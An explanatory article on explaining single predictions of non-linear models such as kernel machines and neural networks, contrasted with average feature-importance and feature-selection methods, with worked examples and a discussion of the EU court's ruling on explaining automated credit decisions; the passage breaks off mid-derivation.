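# Explaining One Prediction of a Non-linear Model versus Selecting Features on Average

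## Why the predictions of non-linear models are hard to read

Explaining an individual prediction means identifying which features of one particular input a trained model's output depends on, such as the entries in a credit application that lowered the score or the pixels of a photograph that raised the score for "horse". Feature selection instead searches for one set of features that supports accurate prediction on average over many inputs. In a linear model, a single list of weights provides much of what both tasks need. A non-linear model has no such list, and its output can depend on one feature for one input and on a different feature for another.

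### Fitting a function to examples

A learned estimator is a function $f$ fitted to examples, the training data. Each example pairs an input $x$, a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ (its features), with a known target. The task is called classification if the target is a category and regression if it is a quantity. Fitting adjusts the parameters of $f$ until its outputs are close to the targets. Practitioners usually call the trained function "the model". In classification, $f(x)$ is usually a score that measures the evidence for a class, and the predicted class depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

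A model can achieve a low error on its training data simply by storing the examples, so researchers hold some examples back as test data. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, did this with the Iris data, a classic collection of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each: the length and width of the sepals and of the petals. They trained a classifier to tell *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, using 100 randomly drawn flowers for training and the other 50 for testing. It classified each flower by the four training flowers most similar to it, and got 3 of the 100 training flowers and 4 of the 50 test flowers wrong. The test error of 8% matters more, although it is imprecise because a single flower changes it by two percentage points. It measures how often the model errs and gives no information about the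 role of the petals or sepals.

The linear model is the easy case:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

In a linear model, raising $x_j$ by one unit changes the output by $w_j$, whatever the starting value of $x_j$ and the values of the other features. Each weight therefore describes the effect of one feature. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. Recording petal length in millimetres instead of centimetres divides its weight by ten without changing any prediction, so people put features on a common scale before comparing weights.

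*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006) is the standard textbook on one family of non-linear models. In its chapter *Regression*, they describe the linear model as simple and interpretable but limited in flexibility. They also give an example of how much accuracy a linear model can lose. The task was to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 inputs (seven joint positions, seven velocities, seven accelerations), with 44,484 examples for training and 4,449 for testing. On an error scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, linear regression scored 0.075 and a Gaussian process, which is non-linear, scored 0.011. Non-linear models are not always more accurate, though. A physical model of the arm as a set of rigid bodies, which is also non-linear, scored 0.104, worse than linear regression.

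Although a sevenfold drop in error is large, many scientists have accepted lower accuracy. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* that many scientific fields had until then preferred linear models because researchers could learn something from the coefficients.

### Kernel machines: one coefficient per training point

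Kernel machines start from similarity. Inputs that lie close together probably have similar targets, as Rasmussen and Williams put the assumption, so the training points near a new input should be informative about it. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, write as

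$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of $\sigma$ the similarity is about 0.61, and at $3\sigma$ it is about 0.01.

With $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ for the training inputs, a kernel machine has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(x, x^{(i)}) + b$$

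The model makes a prediction by comparing the new input with each training input, multiplying each similarity by that training point's coefficient $\alpha_i$, and adding up the products.

This formula is still a linear model, but in another space. A kernel corresponds to a dot product between transformed versions of the inputs, often in a space of very many dimensions (infinitely many for the Gaussian kernel). The coordinates of that space are mixtures of the original features, and nobody computes them. The representer theorem makes this possible because it shows that, for most training problems of this kind, the best solution is a weighted combination of the training points. It is therefore enough to find $n$ coefficients, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls "weightings of individual data points".

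The support vector machine is the best-known case. It classifies $x$ by the sign of $f(x)$. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes and leaves $\alpha_i = 0$ for every training point strictly beyond the margin. The points with non-zero coefficients are called support vectors. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the guide to a widely used Python library, notes that the sum only has to run over these points. In Gaussian process regression, the average prediction is the same kind of sum with $b = 0$. Its coefficients are $\alpha = (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training points, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of training targets. Here, every training point generally contributes to every prediction.

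In both cases the learned coefficients belong to training examples. A support vector machine trained on 100 flowers has up to 100 coefficients, one for each flower, and none for petal length. According to its reference page, scikit-learn's classifier *sklearn.svm.SVC* provides feature weights only for the linear kernel.

For example, suppose a kernel machine has a single training point at $(0, 0)$, with $\alpha = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so that $f(x) = \exp(-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2)$. At the input $(1, 0)$, a small step in $x_1$ changes the output at a rate of −0.61, while a small step in $x_2$ has practically no effect. At $(0, 1)$, the reverse is true. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 1 in both places, so one cannot tell from it which feature matters at a given input.

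The Gaussian process for the robot arm is a partial exception, because it had a separate length-scale for each of its 21 inputs. A length-scale is roughly how far one must move along an input before the function can change much, so an input with a very long length-scale hardly matters anywhere. But the length-scales are the same for every prediction. In the toy case, both features have the same length-scale, so the length-scales cannot distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(0, 1)$ either.

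### Neural networks: weights whose effect depends on the input

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, or layers: $f(x) = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1(x)$, where the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each layer consists of units called neurons. Neuron $j$ in layer $l+1$ computes

$$x_j^{(l+1)} = g\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)} x_k^{(l)} + b_j^{(l)}\Big)$$

The bracketed superscript is the layer number, and the values at layer one are the input features. The function $g$ is non-linear. A common choice is the rectifier, $g(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $g$, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear model. The networks that Lapuschkin and colleagues list have between eight and more than a hundred layers.

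Only the weights in a network's first layer apply to single features, and each feature has one such weight for every neuron in that layer. The effect of these weights on the output depends on all the later layers and on which neurons are active. For example, let $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$. For positive inputs, this network returns the larger of the two features. At $(3, 1)$ the output is 3, and a small change in $x_2$ does not affect it, because the weights of −1 and +1 on $x_2$ cancel. At $(1, 3)$ the weights are the same and the output is again 3, but the first neuron is inactive, so the output depends only on $x_2$.

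Real networks have this problem on a much larger scale. VGG-16, an image classifier often used as a test case, takes in 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) adds that some neurons activate for only a few inputs while others activate for a much wider range, so a single prediction mixes local and global effects.

### Gradient, reference and removal test

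Nearly every attempt to explain the predictions of such models uses the same three tools. The first is the gradient of $f$ at an input $x$, written $\nabla f(x)$. It lists the model's sensitivity to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly from its value in $x$. The gradient of a linear model is the weight vector $w$ at every input, whereas the gradient of the toy kernel machine is $(-0.61, 0)$ at one input and $(0, -0.61)$ at the other. Baehrens and colleagues built their "explanation vectors" from such gradients.

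However, a feature can contribute to a prediction even where the model's sensitivity to it is zero. At $(0, 0)$, the toy kernel machine gives its highest output, 1, but its gradient is zero in both directions. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue more generally that gradient methods analyse how the function varies around an input, which strictly speaking does not explain the prediction. Deep networks add a practical problem. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much more quickly than the score itself.

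Explaining the level of an output requires something to compare it with. A reference is the input, or distribution of inputs, against which we measure a feature's contribution, its share of the output. In a linear model, the contribution of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the reference. Contributions therefore differ from case to case even when the weights do not, and a feature at its reference value contributes nothing, however large its weight. For mildly non-linear models, Samek and colleagues replace the weight in this expression with the gradient at the reference, and choose a nearby input where the output is zero as the reference.

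One example is a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one mixture with a low predicted strength, the low cement content and below-average age lowered the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset this. The sizes of these contributions depend on the reference point they are measured against. In deep networks, a sensible reference point can be hard to find, because an image may look the same as the original and still produce a very different output.

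A removal test checks an explanation by removing features in the order the explanation ranks them and recording how fast the output changes. If the output falls sharply after the first few removals, it depended on the top-ranked features. The tester has to decide what to put in place of a removed feature, and the replacement, such as a grey patch in a photograph, can itself disturb the model.

Lapuschkin and colleagues in effect ran a one-step removal test on two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses image patches into one long statistical summary. For some horse pictures, the explanation of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing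 it significantly weakened that classifier's "horse" decision but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. When a tag was pasted onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

### Good predictions without reasons

Both classifiers had excellent accuracy on the test images, but these came from the same collection and carried the same tags, so the test could not reveal any reliance on the tag. Baehrens and colleagues had described this lack of transparency a decade earlier. Modern tools produce classifiers that predict well on unseen data, but most methods do not explain why a classifier predicted a particular label for a particular instance. The only exception they knew of was the decision tree, where one can follow the branches that a case takes.

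The problem also occurs in newer models than the two kinds of classifier in that experiment. The title of the 2019 paper refers to *Clever Hans*, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, collects cases of the same pattern across fields, including medical imaging models whose output depended on hospital identifiers or scanner properties.

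A model can be fully public and still not be transparent in this sense. If the owner of a support vector machine publishes every support vector and coefficient along with the code, anyone can recompute any prediction exactly, but they still will not know whether the petals or the sepals made the difference. European law makes a similar distinction. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that the person concerned has a right to an explanation that allows them to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over a complex formula does not meet that duty.

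An explanation of one prediction also covers much less than the full mechanism. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the ideal explanation would extract the "whole causal chain from input to output", which they considered out of reach in 2019. Most work instead computes a score for each feature, which doesn't require understanding what any single neuron does.

A figure in the same paper illustrates how such scores behave in the two kinds of model, again using the Iris flowers. Two classifiers separate *Iris setosa* from the other two species using only sepal length and sepal width. The linear classifier has a straight boundary and a single weight vector perpendicular to it, and sepal width is the discriminating feature for every flower. The non-linear classifier has a curved boundary, and the combination of width and length that matters changes from flower to flower. The figure is only an illustration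 and gives no error rates. In the linear model, the sensitivity is the same for every flower, although the contributions would still vary with each flower's measurements. In the non-linear model, the sensitivity varies too, so an explanation worked out for one flower may not hold for the next, even when both get the same label.

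## The two questions: one prediction, or usefulness on average

When Baehrens and colleagues set out to explain single predictions, explanations of a model typically covered the whole training set at once, and feature selection was the main way to produce them. Knowing which subset of features predicts well on average is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. The features that matter for that one prediction can be completely different.

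### Selecting a subset that predicts well

The need for feature selection grew as datasets gained more features. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) recall in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that few fields worked with more than 40 features in 1997. By 2003, a typical task was to distinguish cancer patients from healthy ones by their gene activity, with 6,000 to 60,000 measurements per patient and usually fewer than 100 patients. Guyon and Elisseeff list three aims of feature selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data.

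Removing irrelevant features can improve predictions when data is limited, because a learning algorithm can mistake accidental patterns in those features for real ones. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives an example with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. The tree learned from all six features had 15 decision points, five of which tested irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. The error rate fell to 11.1% when C4.5 used only the three relevant features.

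Guyon and Elisseeff divide feature selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods. A filter chooses features before training starts, without regard to the model that will use them. The simplest filters compute the correlation between each feature and the target and keep the features with the highest values. This is fast, but because a filter ignores the model, it can choose features that lead to poor predictions. Kohavi and John describe a filter called FOCUS, which looks for the smallest set of features that determines the label of every training example. If the patient records in a medical data set include a social security number, FOCUS will pick only that number, because it identifies each patient uniquely, and a model trained on it would predict poorly for new patients.

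A wrapper instead trains the model on one subset of the features, measures its accuracy on held-out data, repeats this with other subsets, and keeps the best. Trying every subset is rarely possible, since even 40 features have more than a trillion subsets, so wrappers try only some of them. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step, while backward elimination starts with all of them and removes the least helpful.

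Embedded methods select features during training. A decision tree does this whenever it chooses a feature to branch on, and some linear methods add a penalty to the training objective that drives many weights to exactly zero. Baehrens and colleagues also count automatic relevance determination as feature selection. It fits a separate length-scale to each input of a Gaussian process, as in the robot-arm model.

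### Relevant features that selection leaves out

Kohavi and John define an optimal feature subset as one that gives the trained classifier the highest possible accuracy, for a particular learning algorithm and data distribution. Such a subset can leave out a feature that carries information about the target. There may be several optimal subsets. For example, if two features are perfectly correlated, either can replace the other.

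They define relevance separately, without reference to any learning algorithm. Write $S_i$ for all the features except $X_i$. The feature $X_i$ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur together,

$$P(Y = y \mid X_i = x_i, S_i = s_i) \neq P(Y = y \mid S_i = s_i)$$

A feature $X_i$ is strongly relevant if it changes the probability of some label even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it fails this condition but adds information about the label to some smaller set of the other features.

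Their example has five binary features, in which $X_4$ is always the opposite of $X_2$ and $X_5$ is always the opposite of $X_3$. The label is 1 if exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1 (XOR). $X_1$ is strongly relevant, because without it the label can't be predicted better than chance. $X_2$ and $X_4$ are only weakly relevant, since either can replace the other, and $X_3$ and $X_5$ are irrelevant. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient subset keeps $X_1$ and only one of $X_2$ and $X_4$, so it drops a relevant feature.

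Even a strongly relevant feature can be missing from the optimal subset. In another of their examples, three binary features take all eight combinations equally often, and the label is 1 if $X_3$ is 1 or if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. All three features are strongly relevant. But suppose the learning algorithm can only produce rules that join conditions with "and". The best such rule uses $X_3$ alone and is right for seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5%. Adding either of the other features makes it worse. The rule is wrong only when $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ and $X_3 = 0$, where the label depends on the omitted features.

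Usefulness also depends on which other features are available. In the XOR example, neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ carries any information about the label on its own, so a filter that scores features one at a time would discard both. Guyon and Elisseeff note that features that look redundant can also help. If two features are independent noisy measurements of the same thing, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A selected subset therefore contains features that work well together for one kind of model, and it can leave out others that are related to the target.

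### The triangle example

An individual explanation gives each feature a score for how the model's output at one input depends on it. Baehrens and colleagues call the result of feature selection an "ensemble view" and illustrate how it differs from individual explanations with points in a plane. One class forms a right-angled triangle, the other surrounds it, and a Gaussian process classifier learns to separate them using the two coordinates. Baehrens and colleagues agree with the conclusion from feature selection that both coordinates are equally important for accurate classification. But along two of the triangle's edges, the classification depends almost completely on one coordinate. Both coordinates matter only along the hypotenuse and at the corners.

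A triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ illustrates the geometry. Swapping the coordinates leaves the triangle unchanged, so if the points are spread symmetrically, any sensible average score must be equal for both coordinates. At the point $(0, 0.5)$, on the left edge, a small step right enters the triangle and a small step left leaves it, while a small step up or down stays on the edge. Only $x_1$ therefore affects the class there. At $(0.5, 0)$, on the bottom edge, only $x_2$ does, and at $(0.5, 0.5)$, on the hypotenuse, both do.

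The direction of the effect also changes. Increasing $x_1$ moves a point into the triangle at the left edge and out of it at the hypotenuse, so the two effects can cancel when averaged.

### Three differences in one contrast

The choice between feature selection and individual explanation combines three choices: whether the score covers one input or many, whether it concerns the model's output or its prediction error, and whether the model stays fixed or is retrained without the feature.

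The most obvious difference between the two questions is the number of inputs they cover. According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), most methods that score features for a whole data set average the scores for individual data points. The individual scores therefore determine the average but can't be recovered from it.

Output and prediction error are easier to confuse. Permutation importance, a widely used average score, measures how much a model's error rises when the values of one feature are shuffled among the examples. This requires the true targets, since the error can't be calculated without them, whereas explaining the output requires only the model and the input.

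An individual explanation therefore exists even for a wrong prediction. Baehrens and colleagues stress that their explanations depend only on the label the model assigned, whether or not it was correct. For the photograph of the Ferrari with the pasted text tag, the prediction "horse" was wrong, but the tag still explained it.

A feature can determine a model's output without reducing its error. Suppose a model outputs $f(x) = x_1$, while the target is a random number independent of $x_1$, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error is 2 both before and after shuffling $x_1$, so the permutation importance of $x_1$ is zero. This shows that $x_1$ did not help the model to be accurate, even though the model uses nothing else. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of such a result, that the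 model ignored the feature, but that interpretation is wrong here.

Permutation importance does not retrain the model, whereas leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) trains a second model on the same data without the feature and compares the two models' errors. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, treats the difference as a simple indication of the predictive value lost by leaving the feature out, and *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) uses the same definition.

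The two procedures can disagree when features overlap. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let the target equal $x_1$, and suppose the model has learned $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. If $x_1$ has variance 1, shuffling it alone raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5. Retraining without $x_1$ leaves the error at 0, because $x_2$ supplies the same information. Both results are right, because the model uses $x_1$ but an equally accurate model could do without it. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly distinguishes a feature's importance in the process that generated the data from its importance in a given estimator, and adds that there is no ground truth for variable importance.

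Shuffling has its own weakness in this example: it produces inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never happens in the data. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) warns that conclusions about a model can then rest on unrealistic data points unlike those it was trained on. One remedy is to draw replacement values that are consistent with the other features. In the copy example, this would leave $x_1$ unchanged, so the score of $x_1$ would drop to zero.

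The table shows how four common methods relate to these two questions. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output when the feature is added to each possible subset of the other features.

| Method | Inputs covered | Quantity it tracks | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one | output | fixed |
| Shapley value | one | output | usually fixed |
| Permutation importance | many | prediction error | fixed |
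| Wrapper selection | many | prediction error | retrained for each subset |

The three choices can be combined in other ways, so it helps to treat them separately. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) describes a local version of permutation importance, which replaces a feature of one input with values from other examples and averages the change in the output. A score called SAGE applies Shapley values to the error by computing them for each example's loss and averaging the results. Baehrens and colleagues describe an approach from 2008 that explains a single prediction by comparing it with the prediction of a model retrained without some of the features. Because this takes so much training, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed replacing the omitted features with neutral values instead. Guyon and Elisseeff describe a feature selection procedure for kernel machines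 that estimates the effect of dropping a feature without retraining, by keeping the coefficients $\alpha_i$ fixed.

### A model that switches between two features

A small model makes it possible to calculate all of these quantities exactly:

$$f(x) = g \cdot x_1 + (1 - g) \cdot x_2$$

The switch feature $g$ equals 1 for 90% of inputs, where the output is $x_1$, and 0 for the other 10%, where the output is $x_2$. All three features are independent, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The target equals $f(x)$ without noise, and the model has learned it with zero error.

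Shuffling $x_1$ gives each input a new value $x_1'$ and changes the output by $g(x_1' - x_1)$. The difference between two independent values with variance 1 has a mean square of 2. This difference affects the output for 90% of inputs, so the squared error rises to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. For $x_2$, the same calculation gives $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. Shuffling $g$ changes the output only if the old and new values of $g$ differ, which has probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The change is the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which also has a mean square of 2, so the error rises to $0.18 \times 2 = 0.36$.

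For feature selection, suppose that only two features are affordable and that the training data are plentiful enough to find the best predictor for each pair:

- With $x_1$ and $g$, the best prediction is $g \cdot x_1$. It is exact when $g = 1$ and equals 0 when $g = 0$, so the error is 0.1.
- With $x_1$ and $x_2$, the position of the switch is unknown. The best prediction is $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, with an error of 0.18.
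- With $x_2$ and $g$, the best prediction is $(1-g) \cdot x_2$, with an error of 0.9.

Selection therefore keeps $x_1$ and $g$ and drops $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is strongly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense. With room for three features, selection would keep $x_2$ too, and the error would fall to zero.

With only three features, choosing a pair means leaving one out, so these errors are also the LOCO scores. The next table adds a third average score, which compares a model trained on one feature alone with a model that has no features. *xplainfi* calls this score leave-one-covariate-in.

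| Feature | Rise in error after shuffling | Rise after retraining without it | Fall in error when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| $g$ | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Shuffling gives exactly twice the LOCO score in each row because the features are independent. The last column ranks $g$ below $x_2$ because knowing a switch's position doesn't help without the values it switches between. A correlation filter would make the same mistake, since the correlations with the target are 0.9 for $x_1$, 0.1 for $x_2$ and 0 for $g$. It would choose $x_1$ and $x_2$, which give almost twice the error of the best pair.

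For the single input $g = 0$, $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = -2$, the output is −2, the value of $x_2$. As long as $g$ is 0, $x_1$ has no effect on the output. Yet $x_1$ comes first in every column of the table, and the best pair does not include $x_2$. A model trained on that pair would predict 0 for this input.

The switch $g$ also matters for this input, because with $g = 1$ the output would have been 1.5. Saying "the output is $x_2$" correctly describes the arithmetic at this input but leaves out why the model used $x_2$. Local permutation importance measures the effect of replacing a feature with values from other inputs. Replacing $x_1$ has no effect, replacing $x_2$ raises the output by 2 on average, and replacing $g$ raises it by 3.15. Other methods would divide the credit between $x_2$ and $g$ differently.

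### Can an average ranking explain one prediction?

The switch model is one instance of a general argument, which goes like this:

1. An explanation of one prediction identifies the features on which the model's output for that input depends.
2. In a non-linear model, those features can differ from one input to another.
3. An average ranking is the same for every input.
4. So if two inputs depend on different features, the ranking is wrong as an explanation of at least one of them.

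The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on how much the relevant features vary from input to input. In the switch model, a ranking with $x_1$ on top fairly describes 90% of the predictions. If a model relies on much the same features across inputs, an average ranking will usually be a good guess. However, the ranking does not show whether a particular input is an exception, and the only way to find out is to examine that input. A ranking by prediction error also has no sign, so a score of 1.8 does not show whether $x_1$ pushed a given output up or down.

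One could also use "explain" for any account of how the model generally behaves. An average ranking of features is a useful part of an explanation in that sense, but it answers a different question and doesn't help someone who wants to know about one output.

In a linear model, the output's sensitivity to each feature is the same for every data point, but the feature's contribution $w_j(x_j - \tilde{x}_j)$ varies with $x_j$. These contributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the reference. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that in a linear model the importance of each feature is the same for every data point, which holds only for sensitivity. If it also held for contributions, a single ranking would cover every case, and the problem would arise only for non-linear models.

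Suppose a lender scores applicants with $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is the time spent at the current address. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the reference is the average applicant, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below −1. Two people are turned down:

| Applicant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Contribution of income | Contribution of time at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
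| Anna | 0.1 | −2 | +0.3 | −2 | −1.7 |
| Ben | −1 | 0.5 | −3 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

If the target follows the same formula, permutation importance is $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ for income and $2 \times 1^2 = 2$ for time at the address. Income is far more important on average, and it is the reason for Ben's refusal. But Anna's income is slightly above average and raised her score, so telling her that income is the most important factor would mislead her about her own case, even though it is true of the model.

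The problem therefore also arises for linear models, at least for anyone who asks about contributions, but it is easy to solve. Once we have a reference, we can calculate every contribution by hand from the weights and the applicant's data. In the switch model, no single list of weights would be enough, because the effect of $x_1$ is 1 for some inputs and 0 for others.

### Who needs which answer

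Scientists usually use a model to learn about the world. Guyon and Elisseeff mention the search for drug leads, where researchers look for genes that separate patients from healthy people. They want genes that do so consistently across patients, so they need an average over many cases. Retraining also suits this purpose, because it tests whether the gene is needed to predict well from the data, not whether one particular model happened to use it. The same laboratory may also need an explanation of a single prediction. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists who must decide how to modify one specific compound and have little interest in the average compound.

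An auditor has to examine the model in use, and retraining would replace it. Averages are also risky here because a fault may affect only a minority of cases. If $x_2$ in the switch model were something a lender is not allowed to consider, its permutation importance of 0.2 would show that the model uses it, but would rank it last. That figure would not reveal that $x_2$ alone provides the score for one applicant in ten. The text tags on a fifth of the horse pictures were a fault of this kind, and Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed them by looking at explanations of individual images.

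Someone who has been refused credit needs the narrowest kind of answer, one about a single input, the actual output, and the model that produced it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) gives some idea of how far European law supports that demand. An Austrian customer had applied for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the automated credit assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. As the example of Anna and Ben suggests, even if she knew that all the weights were equal, she could not tell which of her data had lowered her score.

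The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

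That last suggestion comes close to an individual explanation, and an average ranking could not provide it. The court only suggested it, though, and left the Austrian judges to decide whether it would be enough. The judgment does not require a score for each feature, name any method, or oblige companies to disclose the full algorithm. "Procedure and principles" can also include information that is the same for every applicant. A company cannot refuse outright by citing a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

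The judgment is firmer about which assessment the company has to explain. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score the customer received from the company showed very good credit standing, even though the actual assessment had led to her being refused. If that is what happened, the company must explain how it obtained the actual result, and an accurate account of the more favourable score would not be enough.

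## How kernel machines came to be explained

Around 2010, anyone who wanted to understand one prediction of a kernel machine usually had only a single score per feature for the whole data set.

### One score per feature

Automatic relevance determination, the method behind the robot-arm model's 21 length-scales, divides the difference in each feature by that feature's length-scale $\ell_j$:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big)$$

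Training adjusts the length-scales along with the rest of the model. A very long length-scale removes a feature from every prediction, but a short one doesn't show that the feature affects any particular prediction. In the switch example, the length-scale of $x_2$ has to be short enough for the output to follow $x_2$ when $g = 0$, and the same length-scale applies to the 90% of inputs for which $x_2$ has no effect.

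Recursive feature elimination selects features for support vector machines. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, developed it for DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The procedure trains a linear support vector machine, ranks the genes by their squared weights, discards the lowest-ranked, and trains again on the rest. Retraining matters because a gene's weight depends on which other genes are included.

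On leukaemia data, two genes chosen this way gave no errors in a leave-one-out test, which trains on all patients but one and tests on the one left out. A baseline that chose genes by correlation made one error at best, using 64 genes. On colon cancer data, four genes gave 98% accuracy, against 86% for the baseline. Such results are too favourable if the left-out patient's data was also used to choose the genes.

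The method also drops redundant genes automatically. A model trained on all the genes may still use the dropped ones, so the list of remaining genes is a poor explanation of that model.

The third tool came from brain imaging. The sensitivity map of Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011), in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, sums up a kernel classifier of brain scans in a single image. (This is a different Rasmussen from the author of the Gaussian process textbook.) A 2010 poster by Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues with the same title gives the formula. The score of location $j$ in the brain is

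$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(t \mid x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

where $t$ is the brain state, $x$ is the scan, and in practice the average runs over the training set. In other words, the map takes the sensitivity at every scan, squares it and averages the results.

A simulation on the poster illustrates why the squaring is necessary. Regions A and C of an artificial brain had the same sign during an active state and opposite signs at rest, while two other regions varied at random. Neither A nor C alone carried information about the state. A linear support vector machine reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while one with a non-linear kernel reached 90%. In such a non-linear model, raising C favours "active" when A is positive and "rest" when A is negative, so a plain average of the gradients would be near zero. Squaring the gradients keeps both regions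 on the map but loses the direction of their effects.

The poster also reports results on real scans of eight people tapping with the left or right hand. Three kernel classifiers identified the hand with almost equal accuracy, but high accuracy did not guarantee a reproducible map. The support vector machine had an accuracy of 99.1% and a map reproducibility of 0.86, logistic regression had 98.9% and 0.89, and the relevance vector machine, which kept only three training points on average, had 98.0% and 0.44. A follow-up by Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, introduced signed maps that show how a classifier works in different parts of the input domain.

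### The explanation vector

Baehrens and colleagues used gradients too, but they kept the gradient at each input as an answer in its own right. For a classifier with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for the positive class. The explanation vector of an input $x_0$ is

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The vector has one entry per feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows by how much. The vector points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. That direction can combine several features, which a method that changes one feature at a time would miss.

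For more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues use the probability that the input does *not* belong to the class $\hat{y}$ that the classifier assigned to $x_0$:

$$\zeta(x_0) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x} P(Y \neq \hat{y} \mid X = x)\Big|_{x = x_0}$$

The signs now have the opposite meaning. A positive entry means that increasing the feature would make the assigned label less probable.

A Gaussian process classifier provides $p(x)$ directly. It computes a kernel sum $f(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$, which measures its uncertainty about $f(x)$, and converts them into a probability:

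$$p(x) = \Phi(u), \qquad u = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + v(x)}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Writing $\varphi$ for the normal density, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = \varphi(u)\left(\frac{\nabla f}{\sqrt{1+v}} - \frac{f\,\nabla v}{2(1+v)^{3/2}}\right)$$

For the Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, the entries of $\nabla f$ are

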